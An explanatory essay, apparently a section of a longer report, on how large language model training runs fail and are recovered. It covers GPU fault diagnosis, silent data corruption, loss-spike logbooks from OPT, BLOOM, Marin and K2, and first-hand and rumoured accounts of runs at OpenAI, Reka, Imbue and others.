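A broken GPU is usually easy to detect. At ByteDance, software detected such failures in about a minute, and finding the faulty machine took another 2 to 15 minutes. Hung communication, slow machines and wrong arithmetic are the faults that used to require an expert.

A job hangs when one chip never finishes its part of an exchange. The job then sits idle until a timer runs out, often after 10 to 30 minutes. Kokolis and colleagues point out that the GPU reporting the timeout may be healthy and waiting for another that stalled while loading data. Meta's newer tool records which exchanges each GPU has joined and maps which GPUs are waiting for which. The chain of waiting GPUs ends at the one holding up the others. Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool with about 1,500 deliberate faults in jobs of several hundred GPUs, and it identified the right server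 in 97.8% of cases.

When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares what the program on each machine is doing. Most healthy machines are at the same point in the code, so the software finds the machines that differ and removes the whole group they belong to. This uses spare hardware in place of skilled diagnosis. On the 9,600-GPU cluster, it could mean discarding eight machines to get rid of one or two bad ones. An expert could have kept the good machines, but thousands of GPUs would have sat idle during the investigation.

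A slow machine is harder to notice than a failed one because the run continues, but at the pace of the slowest machine. The MegaScale engineers timed the same calculation on every machine and found that about 0.5% were much slower than the rest. Meta's tool looks for the GPU that spends the least time exchanging data, since a slow GPU starts each exchange last and doesn't have to wait for the others.

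In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues examined five months of ByteDance records and found that some slowdowns don't come from a bad machine. *MegaScale* describes a run that gradually lost speed. Software measurements showed that computing time per step and network bandwidth were constant. From this, the engineers inferred that some chips were starting their data exchange late. A small experiment showed that the late chips kept changing, which ruled out a few bad machines as the cause. The problem was in the code, partly because each program cleared out unused memory at irregular times.

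Silent data corruption is the hardest failure to find. A defective chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error, and the next data exchange spreads it to every other chip. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists six interruptions from this cause during Llama 3's training and cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained Gemini. Operators usually notice the problem when the loss becomes NaN ("not a number") or jumps suddenly, although loss spikes also have causes unrelated to hardware. On Meta's 32,000 GPUs, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than ten million, and the engineers traced them to the server that held them.

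Meta and ByteDance now both test for corruption by repeating calculations. Meta's engineers switch off every source of random variation, run identical training steps on different servers, and suspect any server whose answer differs. For faults that appear only when machines work together, ByteDance's ByteRobust software runs a shortened job on small groups. With 24 machines numbered from 0, it first forms six groups of four consecutive machines, then regroups them by their remainder after division by six. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails in the first round and the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails in the second, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups. The method assumes a single faulty machine, which was usually the case at ByteDance. Nvidia's diagnostic program caught only 70% of corrupting chips at ByteDance.

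### What software now does without people

ByteRobust tries its least disruptive remedies first. It checks GPUs every 10 seconds and network parts every 30, and if a check clearly identifies a bad machine, the software immediately replaces it with a spare that has already passed its tests. When the cause is unclear, it stops the job and runs diagnostics. If they find nothing, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the engineers' code, and it runs the group tests only if that doesn't work. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, only 1.23% of failures needed those tests.

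Reverting to older code handles staff mistakes, which are common. In ByteDance's largest jobs, Wan and colleagues attributed 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses in one month to user code. Hardware diagnostics would not have found those 41. Reverting automatically lets training continue while the responsible team looks for its error.

One result from Meta's research clusters suggests that experience can even mislead. Researchers there used to exclude servers that they believed had made their jobs fail. They excluded many servers, but Kokolis and colleagues found no strong correlation between these exclusions and actual failures. Individual researchers had seen too few failures to distinguish a faulty server from chance. A program that combined repair tickets, error codes and past failures identified 40 faulty servers with over 85% accuracy. After the operators removed them, the share of large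 jobs that failed fell from 14% to 4%.

### Problems that users of open frameworks report

Companies with thousands of servers write their own tools, but most newcomers start from public frameworks, and their problems appear in public bug reports. *An Empirical Study of Issues in Large Language Model Training Systems* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 300 reports and their fixes from DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The most common causes were incorrect use of the software's functions (20%), wrong configuration (18%) and ordinary coding errors (16%). The researchers blame the frameworks' rapid change, their many external dependencies and the reliance on configuration files. The usual testing and debugging methods often missed faults in parallel training and large-scale numerical work.

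Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, looked more directly at users. They excluded problems that the framework's developers had solved by changing it, leaving 849 reports. Of the problems in setting up communication between machines, 95% do not occur in general-purpose software, so ordinary programming experience gives little preparation for them. Yet the remedies were mostly simple. Installing compatible versions solved 37%, and adjusting communication and other distributed features solved 32%.

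A better manual could supply most of this knowledge. However, the sample leans towards easy problems, because Ma and colleagues used only closed reports with a clear description and at least one reply. Only 48 of the 849 reports concern Megatron-LM, the framework behind both Apertus and MegaScale. A keyword search of Stack Overflow, the main public forum for programming questions, found just six posts about it, presumably because people who train on thousands of GPUs ask their colleagues instead.

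### How much of the software is public

The training frameworks are free, and so are the main programs for scheduling jobs, testing the network and recording what a stalled process is doing. ByteDance and Meta have also published detailed designs of their recovery systems, including many of the time limits and the procedure for finding a machine that corrupts data. But ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, has about 40,000 lines of code and relies on the company's internal scheduler, and Meta's system uses its own modified communication library. A newcomer with only the papers would have to write and test a lot of software. Some settings also have to come from the operator's own failure history. For example, ByteRobust uses past failure rates to calculate how many spare machines to keep ready, which was four for a job on 1,024 machines.

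The MegaScale comparison gives an idea of what in-house engineering adds to a public framework. On 12,288 GPUs, Megatron-LM reached 41.2% of the chips' peak speed and ByteDance's modified version reached 55.2%, so the same hardware did a third more work. In a breakdown on 256 GPUs, about half of the gain came from changes to the model and optimizer, and most of the rest came from better overlap between communication and computation.

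On clusters of about 10,000 GPUs, using better failure recovery to raise effective training time from 90% to 97% yields 8% more training. A developer could get the same gain by running for a few more days, and the Apertus recipe saved far more. At 100,000 GPUs, the gain is between 16% and 80%, depending on which of Meta's failure rates applies, and buying enough extra chips to match it would cost a great deal.

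Software also handles familiar faults better than new ones. Faulty GPUs used to be the main cause of interruptions in Meta's large job, but after years of work on them they ranked fourth, at 7% of interruptions. Faults in PCIe devices, which plug into a server's internal data connection, had been negligible in the previous version of the job but now caused 18%, partly because of a firmware bug in the storage drives. Wan and colleagues say that diagnostic tools lag behind each new generation of GPUs, so their own cruder methods matter most when a cluster is new. One of Nvidia's diagnostics caused a slowdown by removing a limit that engineers had placed on the chips' clock speed. Researchers are still building general tools. Cui, Zhang and colleagues complain in *FLARE* that existing tools each cover only specific problems, and Guan, Yin and colleagues write in *EROICA* that methods from older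 distributed systems hardly apply.

In Meta's research clusters, a new health check usually followed an informal report from somebody who had encountered a fault that the existing checks missed. A developer that buys older chips can benefit from this work, but one that buys the newest, as Trinity's engineers did with their B300s, has to do more of it itself. The biggest operators have the most chances to learn. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs was interrupted about nine times a day, and the 504-GPU cluster about once every three days. A fault that accounts for one failure in a hundred would appear about every 11 days in the large job and about every ten and a half months on the small cluster.

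## Logbooks of unstable runs

A run can also go wrong even when every machine is working properly. When the loss jumps, someone has to decide whether to wait, return to an earlier checkpoint or change a setting. A few teams have published records of what they tried, including what failed. These records are the closest AI equivalent to Collins's observation of the sapphire experiment.

### Three runs in 16-bit arithmetic

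Meta released a logbook with OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) summarises two months of training on 992 A100 GPUs. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The engineers swapped out over 100 servers during a job that needed about 124 at a time. *opt 175b*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, puts the job's uptime at 52 to 59%.

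The loss also kept diverging. OPT used FP16, a 16-bit number format that can't hold values above about 65,000 and rounds very small ones to zero. To protect small gradients (the corrections that training computes for each parameter), the software multiplies the loss by a scaling factor, which it lowers whenever a result overflows. Before or during a divergence, this factor tended to collapse, and the outputs of the model's last layer tended to grow. The engineers would lower the learning rate and restart from an earlier checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's outputs would shrink. Resetting the scaling factor also fixed some divergences. They tightened the cap on gradient size and installed a newer version of Megatron. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but learning stalled, so they changed back. The learning-rate schedule in their paper records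 these decisions, which replaced the original plan.

BigScience, an open collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, had already run into similar trouble with a trial model of 104 billion parameters. The project's page, *tr8-104B-wide*, describes an experiment with "no intention to complete it". The engineers expected instability above 100 billion parameters. To provoke it, they chose an unusually wide design, which they trained on GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory. They then spent months trying unsuccessfully to stop the instability by rewinding the run, skipping data and halving the learning rate. Changing the random seed usually moved the problem elsewhere. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) reproduces curves in which each restart makes a little progress before the loss diverges again.

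The model that followed, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters and trained for three and a half months on 384 A100s with a single spike, from which it recovered in 200 steps. Its engineers had switched to BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a far wider range of numbers with fewer significant digits. They had also cleaned the data and added a step that rescales the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. They started from smaller random weights, with a spread of 0.0048 instead of Megatron's default of 0.02. They also reduced the ratio of layer width to number of layers from 512 to about 205, close to the usual range.

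Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* attributes much of BLOOM's smooth training curve to BF16. In *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, Bekman and Foreman count smaller starting weights among the crucial reasons. BLOOM made these changes all at once, so its curve doesn't show how much each one contributed.

A third team kept FP16 and made it work. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, had 96 servers of eight A100s for 60 days. BF16 used about 15% more memory in their tests, and older GPUs did not support it. More than 30 preliminary trials at full scale failed. The researchers noticed that the gradient norm, the overall size of the corrections, usually jumped a few steps before a collapse, and that the embeddings caused the jump. Their remedy replaces each embedding w with

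w′ = αw + (1 − α) × stop(w)

where stop(w) has the same value as w but passes no correction back. The two terms add up to w, so the model's predictions don't change, but the embeddings receive only α times the usual gradient. Setting α to 0.1 removed most spikes. The final run diverged three times late in training, and shrinking the gradient further helped each time. Hugging Face calls training huge models in FP16 "a no-no", but GLM-130B shows that changing the format was only one way out.

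### Skipping the data

The training loss of Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, spiked roughly 20 times. According to *COPUS* (2026), its engineers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the data that had triggered the spike. They never found the root cause, but they tested whether the skipped text was bad by training on the same batches from a different checkpoint. No spike appeared, so the spikes came from the combination of particular data and a particular state of the model.

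Skipping batches may not fix the cause of loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes small-scale experiments in which the software skipped every batch with an abnormally high loss. This delayed the spikes but didn't prevent them, which suggests that the weakness lay in the model and optimizer. PaLM's engineers may only have been postponing the next spike, though that can be enough if the run ends first.

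### Marin changes the design mid-run

The fullest account of a rescue comes from Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its experiments while they are running. In 2025 it trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Google's TPUs, at first on spare capacity that Google could reclaim at any time. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the run recovered from these interruptions almost automatically. But the loss spiked much more often than in Marin's 8-billion-parameter model, although it always recovered quickly.

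When the team posted the curve, some outsiders said the run was doomed, while people the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine. At about step 56,400, the engineers lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2. At about step 72,200, they began to limit unusually large parameter updates, and after a tip from a researcher at another laboratory, they added a rule to skip such updates altogether. They also accidentally switched off one of these safeguards for several thousand steps. According to Marin's retrospective, the measures made the spikes smaller but did not eliminate them.

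Around step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the loss rose and did not return to its old level. The engineers rebuilt the optimizer's state from an earlier checkpoint, which delayed the problem by a few thousand steps. They then tried a different optimizer, Muon, which seemed to work at first but also failed. Finally, they added QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors used to calculate how relevant each earlier token is, and continued training from the old weights. The loss worsened briefly, recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and did not spike again.

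Marin's engineers knew about QK-Norm, which other laboratories had recommended. "We just thought it wasn't a **necessary** idea," they wrote in Marin's log at the time. They had some reason to think so, because their 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both been stable without it. They had all the information they needed, but they misjudged whether their own run required the change.

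A less obvious fault led the team to discard over a trillion tokens of training, whereas the failed attempts to stop the spikes had used only tens of billions. In the last stage, the training loss shifted near step 190,000 and stayed at its new level, but the loss on held-out text did not change, which suggested a problem with the data. Poor shuffling had grouped similar documents together. The team also found that test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked into the training data. The leak lowered the model's score because the leaked questions were formatted differently from the standard test. The engineers repeated the whole stage with a better shuffle and cleaner data.

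### Experience does not always carry over

DeepSeek reported that it trained DeepSeek-V3, its 2024 model, without a rollback or an irrecoverable loss spike. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes the next generation, reports "notable instability challenges" in training mixture-of-experts models with over a trillion parameters. DeepSeek's engineers capped the values inside one component and wrote software that responds to a spike with a short rollback. For a while afterwards, the software chooses the sub-networks for each token in advance, so that this choice no longer changes in step with the rest of the model. The company's experience did not prevent the instability, but it may have helped the engineers automate the response.

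The most detailed record from 2026 is *K2-Horizon*, by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *K2-Horizon* is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The team trained six models on servers with eight H200 GPUs each. The largest has 375 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion per token, and its pretraining covered 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps.

Four of the smaller models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with nearly the same recipe, with hyperparameters scaled to model size. The table gives their spike counts, including spikes in stretches of training that the team later discarded.

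| Model | Spikes | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 billion | 226 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 509 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 105 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion, mixture-of-experts | 33 | 5 | 2,072 |

The same engineers trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models on the same batches at every step, but the smaller model had almost five times as many spikes. Neither the data nor the team's skill can explain the difference. The result also makes a smooth trial run at one size weak evidence about another, as Marin had found.

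In the K2 Team's earlier model, *K2-V2* (2025), most spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the new 32-billion-parameter model, the closest counterpart to K2-V2, only about half did. The team suspects the difference arose because the new runs held the learning rate at its peak instead of lowering it gradually.

### One spike, step by step

The loss of the 375-billion-parameter model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 of its first phase. Operators can hardly predict such a jump. The K2 Team tested the gradient norm, the warning sign from GLM-130B, and found a useful signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun. Operators therefore have to diagnose spikes afterwards, and it makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to test.

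The easiest response to a spike is to wait. Half of the spikes in the retained part of that phase lasted four steps or fewer. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), about the Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which do little harm, from wide ones, which can reduce test scores to the level of guessing. *BioMatrix* (2026) compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful damage. But Marin's fatal spike was small, and the team recognised it only because the loss settled at a higher level. An operator who waits to see where the loss settles may be paying for training that will have to be discarded.

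The next possible cause is hardware. The K2 Team restarted from the last checkpoint, losing at most 250 steps plus the time the restart took. A random fault should not recur, but of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within the next four steps. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a more thorough check for a chemistry model, whose spikes recurred on three generations of Nvidia GPU, but few teams have access to that many clusters. Changing machines can also change the numbers when no hardware is faulty. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), one part of the loss shifted after a move to another cluster because the software now split each batch differently.

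A spike that returns at the same step after a restart suggests a problem in the data, since a restarted run normally reads the same batches in the same order. Reading the batch to find the problem is impractical because its 34 million tokens are about as long as 250 novels, and Bekman and Foreman warn that a suspicious batch usually contains nothing unusual. Automatic searches can catch crude faults. Mellum2's engineers traced two early spikes to text such as a single token repeated from beginning to end. They also traced 16 regular dips in each training phase to duplicates that their sorting had put in the same place in each of 16 files.

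The other way to test whether the data caused a spike is to train on it again from an older checkpoint. The K2 Team went back to step 196,000 and retrained for about 3,500 steps, and this time there was no spike at the point where the run had failed. If the replay used the same batches, this repeats PaLM's result.

Numerical error is harder to isolate, because the operator has to guess which calculation to repeat in a more precise format. *InfiX-V1* (2026) traces most of that model's spikes to too little precision and to extreme values inside the model. The imprecise format was BF16, which had worked well for BLOOM. It keeps so few digits that two close scores could round to the same value, which could send a token to the wrong sub-network. Using BF16 to encode token positions early in training also caused noticeably more spikes. The engineers began clipping extreme values mid-run, and the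 loss rose briefly before falling below that of a run without clipping.

If no other explanation fits, the learning rate may be too high. Lowering it can confirm the cause and fix the instability, but the chemistry team found that a rate low enough to prevent spikes slowed learning and left a worse final loss. Apertus may have suffered the same effects from its first step. An operator who lowers the rate after every spike could finish with a stable but mediocre model.

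How far back to rewind is a separate decision. Suppose that going back to the latest checkpoint costs s steps and works with probability p, and that going back to a much older one costs d steps and always works. Trying the latest first then costs s + (1 − p)d on average, compared with d for going straight to the older one. It is worth trying if

s < p × d

In the K2 run, for example, spikes soon reappeared after the rollback, and near step 200,520 the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times. It got past that point only when the team went back to step 200,000. Here s was about 20 steps and d about 520, so a restart was worth trying if it had more than a 4% chance of success. Forty failures suggest the chance was lower. The retries used at least 800 steps, not counting the restarts themselves, so the deeper rollback would have taken fewer steps. But an engineer doesn't know in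 advance which older checkpoint is safe. It took a rollback of 3,500 steps the first time and about 500 the second.

Most of those retries needed nobody's attention. Every 30 minutes a program reads the recent losses, and it restarts the run if ten in a row exceed 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2. People chose those thresholds and must change them if the normal loss shifts. The K2 Team deliberately let the program retry the same checkpoint repeatedly, because an engineer can tell from repeated failures that the checkpoint is bad. People still decide how far to rewind. Even the deepest of the large model's 40 rollbacks set it back by less than 1% of its pretraining steps.

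### Why a successful fix proves little

Some runs recover by luck. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs that differ only in their random seed; two diverged and two did not. Its experiments therefore repeat each setting with 20 seeds and report the share that fail. The logbook of a single large run cannot provide such a rate. When OPT's engineers lowered the learning rate and the loss recovered, the restart alone might have been enough. Marin's evidence that QK-Norm helped is stronger, because several other remedies had failed from nearly the same point and the spikes did not return during the rest of training. Still, the team says that larger models have trained well without QK-Norm, so better settings might have made the original design work.

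Published loss curves also leave out failures. Of the 376 spikes in the pretraining of the 375-billion-parameter K2 model, 222 were on discarded stretches, and a plot of the final path would show none of these. Some were repeats of the same failure. Sirovatka and colleagues report no spikes for the finished Trinity models, but that record likewise leaves out the unstable first attempts. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), on training a 120-billion-parameter model on a single server, warns that the most dangerous faults produce a plausible loss and a plausible checkpoint. Its account of some failures relies on session records because nobody had saved the original evidence. Apart from the 104B trial, all of these logbooks describe runs that produced a model.

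The logbooks show where the operators got help. The engineers who wrote DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM advised BigScience. After training a 530-billion-parameter model themselves, they told it to avoid FP16, but by then BigScience had learned the same thing from months of failure. Marin thanks six people by name for advice on loss spikes, though the advice was contradictory. Personal contact helped both teams, but the remedies that lasted were short enough to publish. Marin got QK-Norm by switching to the published design of Qwen3, and anyone who copies that design now gets the same protection without experiencing the spikes first.

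## Participants' accounts of runs that failed or disappointed

Many training runs have left no public logbook, and the only evidence is what people said afterwards. Some participants gave their names. Other people talked to journalists anonymously, and a few stories are only rumours, which deserve the least trust.

### Two years of work on GPT-4.5

The people who trained GPT-4.5 were proud of it, and its high price and cool reception don't show that the training went badly. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest chat model. Fortune (2025) reported that it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's technical paper called it "not a frontier model" until the company deleted the line a few hours later. By July OpenAI had withdrawn it from developers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model was proof that scaling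 could continue.

Three of them discussed the work with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in an April 2025 video. The account is first-hand and the speakers are named, but OpenAI published it. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a machine-generated summary of the conversation, and *GPT-4.5*, by the former Microsoft engineer Glenn Lockwood, quotes long passages of the conversation.

The GPT-4.5 project started about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. The team prepared for a year before training began and used several large trial runs to test whether planned changes would still help at greater scale. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), an article written with the help of AI, reports that the engineers started from GPT-4's configuration and added new elements one by one. They launched the run with known problems unsolved because fixing everything first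 would have delayed it too long. No single cluster was big enough, so they had to train across several. The work took hundreds of people. At one point the run was projected to finish in two years, but that estimate came down as the engineers repaired the system during training.

One fault produced several symptoms that seemed unrelated. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in PyTorch's sum function on a code path that few other users trigger. When an engineer fixed it, all the symptoms disappeared. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described a crash that happened once in a hundred or a thousand steps and would have been easy to dismiss. A run as long as the largest K2 model's would need 450 restarts if it crashed once every thousand steps.

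These engineers were among the most experienced in the field, yet their collective vote ranked the true cause last. That is hard to reconcile with the view that experts already know the answers. They found the cause because somebody kept reading code when a less stubborn team might have lived with the crashes. The Glasgow physicists said they had learned much the same patience from Checkhov.

Experience may matter more for deciding when to worry. One team member said that about half the time a run looked really bad and then turned out fine, and compared reading the signals to reading tea leaves. Stopping the run at every such alarm would waste a lot of computing time, but an engineer who ignored them all would have missed the summation bug.

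Altman also asked how small a team could now rebuild GPT-4, and the answer was five to ten people. Those people would have OpenAI's software, clusters and colleagues, so the estimate measures how much of the company's know-how has moved into its tools, not whether five outsiders could do it. The team's comments on what now limits OpenAI favour a rival explanation, that the scarce input is data. They said compute had been the constraint up to GPT-4, but some kinds of data had become scarcer for GPT-4.5.

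### Why operators prefer shorter runs

In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) describes a similar effort from the operators' side. He spent a year at Microsoft supporting the training of what he calls a massive model on a massive cluster. He doesn't name the model, but his dates and quotations match GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained on Microsoft's machines, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025).

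Lockwood's engineers were working with GPUs that were practically the first off the production line, and the processors, network cards and packaging around them were also new. Automatic recovery like ByteDance's depends on recognising a fault or identifying the machine that caused it, but these engineers were getting cryptic error messages that nobody had seen before. Specialists had to watch the run day and night while the company paid for the GPUs whether they worked or not. Lockwood knows few people who have done this and would do it again. If that is typical, the skill is scarce partly because the people who have it leave the job, and a laboratory that waits too long between large runs could lose it in the way MacKenzie and Spinardi expected weapons laboratories to.

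Lockwood also had data on about two dozen production training runs, most of which seemed to last hours or days rather than weeks or months. He explains that a job that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs should take about three days on 100,000, using the same number of GPU-hours. Shorter runs are easier on the staff, and they reveal a bad design before the team has spent weeks on it.

Using ten times as many GPUs to finish a month-long run in three days doesn't reduce the number of hardware faults. At the rate Meta measured on its 32,000-GPU job, both runs would have about 86 failures, and each failure in the shorter run would stop ten times as many GPUs. The tenfold speed-up also assumes ideal scaling. In an example from Dwarkesh's notes, training gains nothing from batches above 10 million tokens, and each sequence has 10,000 tokens. A batch of that size holds 1,000 sequences, so simply dividing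 the data can't keep more than 1,000 GPUs busy.

The main benefit for a newcomer may be practice. A team that trains ten moderate models in a year starts and finishes ten runs, rather than the single run of a team training one enormous model. Lockwood concludes more broadly that better models no longer need bigger supercomputers. Chen drew the opposite conclusion from what is apparently the same model, and one expensive product isn't enough evidence to show who is right. Lockwood now works for VAST, which sells data systems to AI companies.

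### Rented clusters and single attempts at Reka

In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness* (2024), Yi Tay describes training models at Reka, the start-up he co-founded after leaving Google. Reka leased several clusters, each with hundreds or thousands of chips, and could not tell beforehand how well each would work. Some were merely annoying to use, while others failed every few hours and were unusable. Even clusters from the same provider differed greatly. On some, the storage was so slow that saving a checkpoint timed out, and some providers accidentally deleted checkpoints.

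In Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, an interview from the same year, Tay added that newly installed servers were usually the worst. Reka's engineers kept sending bad ones back for repair and took turns watching the jobs at night. When one server stopped a job, Reka paid for the time all the others sat idle, because no provider would accept that risk.

Tay had come from Google, where he once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month, and it never failed. He suspects that a good hardware team handled problems he never heard about. He had helped lead the work on PaLM 2, but he found Nvidia's software alien and had never had to set up a cluster. So a researcher can spend years at a leading laboratory without learning how it keeps its machines running. A company that hires such a person gets know-how about models, but may not discover until later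 that it lacks the know-how to run the hardware.

A large company can test its ideas on progressively larger models and keep the ones that work. Reka couldn't afford that, so it ran a few short trials, changed many things at once and relied on what Tay calls gut feeling. Researchers call a full attempt of this kind a "yolo run", from "you only live once". Tay thinks intuition from earlier jobs is one of the simplest explanations for why so few trials were enough.

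Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, had seen colleagues make such runs work on the first or second try. "I do not know how these researchers do it," Wei wrote, in a passage the podcast's hosts reproduce. This sounds like Collins's fifth class, an ability people have without knowing how they exercise it. But witnesses remember successes more readily than failures. If 40 researchers each made one attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success, about four would succeed on the first try without any special ability. Repeated success by the same few people would be better evidence, but Wei doesn't say whether that happened.

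Reka's timetable is evidence about which input was scarce. Tay left Google around the end of March 2023, but most of the computers Reka had ordered arrived only in December. Until then it had 500 older A100 GPUs. It released its 21-billion-parameter model in February 2024 and its largest, Reka Core, in April. Latent Space called Core the only model in GPT-4's class from outside the big laboratories. So the company waited about eight months for chips and needed about four more to produce its best model, with three to five people working on pretraining. That team size is close to OpenAI's estimate for rebuilding GPT-4. Reka didn't have OpenAI's code, but it had people who had trained large models before.

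### What Imbue could pass on

Another start-up, Imbue, trained a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024. It kept the model private but published much of what it had learned about the machines in *From bare metal to a 70B model*, a long guide with scripts attached. The blogger Stephen Downes noted that the instructions require 4,088 H100 GPUs in 511 computers.

Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, described the work in Latent Space's *State of the Art*. The network had 12,000 cables, and a slightly loose connection at any of their 24,000 ends could cause trouble. Some of the machines were among the first of their kind, and Dell had to change their firmware. Some machines came back from a restart with new faults, so Imbue's engineers wrote a check that reads every line a computer prints while starting up and flags any line that is new or out of order. Albrecht's favorite failure was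 a GPU that added two numbers incorrectly without giving an error message.

Only three to six people at Imbue worked on this, along with many more from Dell, Nvidia and other suppliers. Albrecht thought the faults were easier to fix because Imbue dealt directly with the manufacturers instead of going through a cloud company. Reka had to rely on its providers for support, and in Tay's experience providers sometimes blamed the customer.

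Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at Databricks, asked Albrecht how much Imbue would have to redo on another H100 cluster in a different building and from a different manufacturer. Albrecht expected most of the lessons to apply and the work to go much faster. But he added that the next cluster would probably be ten times as large and use a different chip, "and then who knows?" Many of the scripts were also too specific to Imbue's own cluster for anyone else to use without changes.

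### Press reports and rumours

Journalists have reported two other disappointments, citing unnamed sources. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta went on to recruit heavily from its rivals. In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers working in its office, and had gone back to training on Nvidia's. If so, an experienced team failed despite daily help from the chip's makers. This supports the view that hardware is the limit, or at least suggests that skill acquired on one company's chips is much less useful on another's.

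Dwarkesh's notes from May 2026 give technical reasons why runs go wrong and link them to three named models. The claims about those models are rumours from a conversation with somebody Dwarkesh doesn't identify. The faults themselves are real possibilities that anyone can work through on paper.

Llama 4's performance was underwhelming, and the rumour is that the cause was how it assigned tokens to experts, the sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model. If each token goes to the experts that score highest for it, some experts get far too much work. Developers can instead let each expert pick the tokens that score highest for it, up to a fixed number, which balances the load exactly. Suppose an expert has room for two tokens out of three, and their scores, in the order of the text, are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. It takes the first and third. If the third had scored 0.4, it would have taken the first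 and second. So how the model processes the second token depends on the third, which is the token it is supposed to be predicting at that point. The model can learn to use this leak during training, but when it generates text, the next token doesn't exist yet and the leak is no longer there to help.

The story about Google's Gemini 2 Pro involves a related leak. Here each token selects its experts, but an expert that receives too many tokens drops those with the lowest scores, so a later token with a high score can push out an earlier one.

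The third rumour concerns GPT-4, whose first training attempt supposedly suffered because the chips added up their corrections in FP16, the 16-bit format that also caused problems in OPT's training. FP16 keeps 11 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number only up to 2¹¹, or 2,048. Between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only the even numbers. If you start from zero and add 1 ten thousand times, the total is correct until it reaches 2,048. The next result should be 2,049, but that is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2,048. The same happens with every later addition, so the final total is 2,048 instead of 10,000, too small by a factor of about 4.9. Dwarkesh's notes put the stall at 1,024 and the error at a factor of ten, but FP16 can represent 1,025.

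The order of addition matters a great deal. If the chips add the ones in groups of 100 and then add the 100 group totals one after another, the same format gives 9,936, an error of 0.6%. Real corrections vary in sign and size, so a real sum would not stall so neatly. But an engineer who checked the code on a small job, with few numbers to add, might see nothing wrong.

Dwarkesh's source considered bias, an error in the same direction at every step, much worse than random noise. If each of 10,000 steps adds an independent random error of typical size e, the errors partly cancel and their sum is typically about 100e, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. If every step errs by e in the same direction, the total is 10,000e. For the same reason, the source wanted laboratories to be disciplined about combining improvements, since a change that seems to help can mask several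 small biases. OpenAI's year of trial runs is consistent with that advice, unlike Reka's reliance on gut feeling.

### Who gains when the work sounds hard

Most of the people who describe these difficulties had something to sell, or a result to explain.

| Account | Grade | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team | Named, first-hand | A costly model looks better if making it was a feat |
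| Lockwood on Microsoft's cluster | Named, first-hand, without naming the model | Works for a supplier of AI data systems |
| Tay on Reka | Named, first-hand | Poor equipment makes a young company's results more impressive |
| Albrecht and Frankle, in Latent Space | Named, first-hand | Frankle's company trains models for customers |
| Behemoth, and DeepSeek on Huawei chips | Press reports | Sources unknown |
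| Dwarkesh's notes on three models | Anonymous hearsay | Source unknown |

Frankle said openly that Databricks has "gone through this suffering" and turned the lessons into a product for its customers. In MLOps Community's *The Art and Science of Training LLMs* (2024), an episode that Databricks sponsored, two of his colleagues discussed the many ways training can fail. All three had a commercial reason not to say that a competent customer could manage alone.

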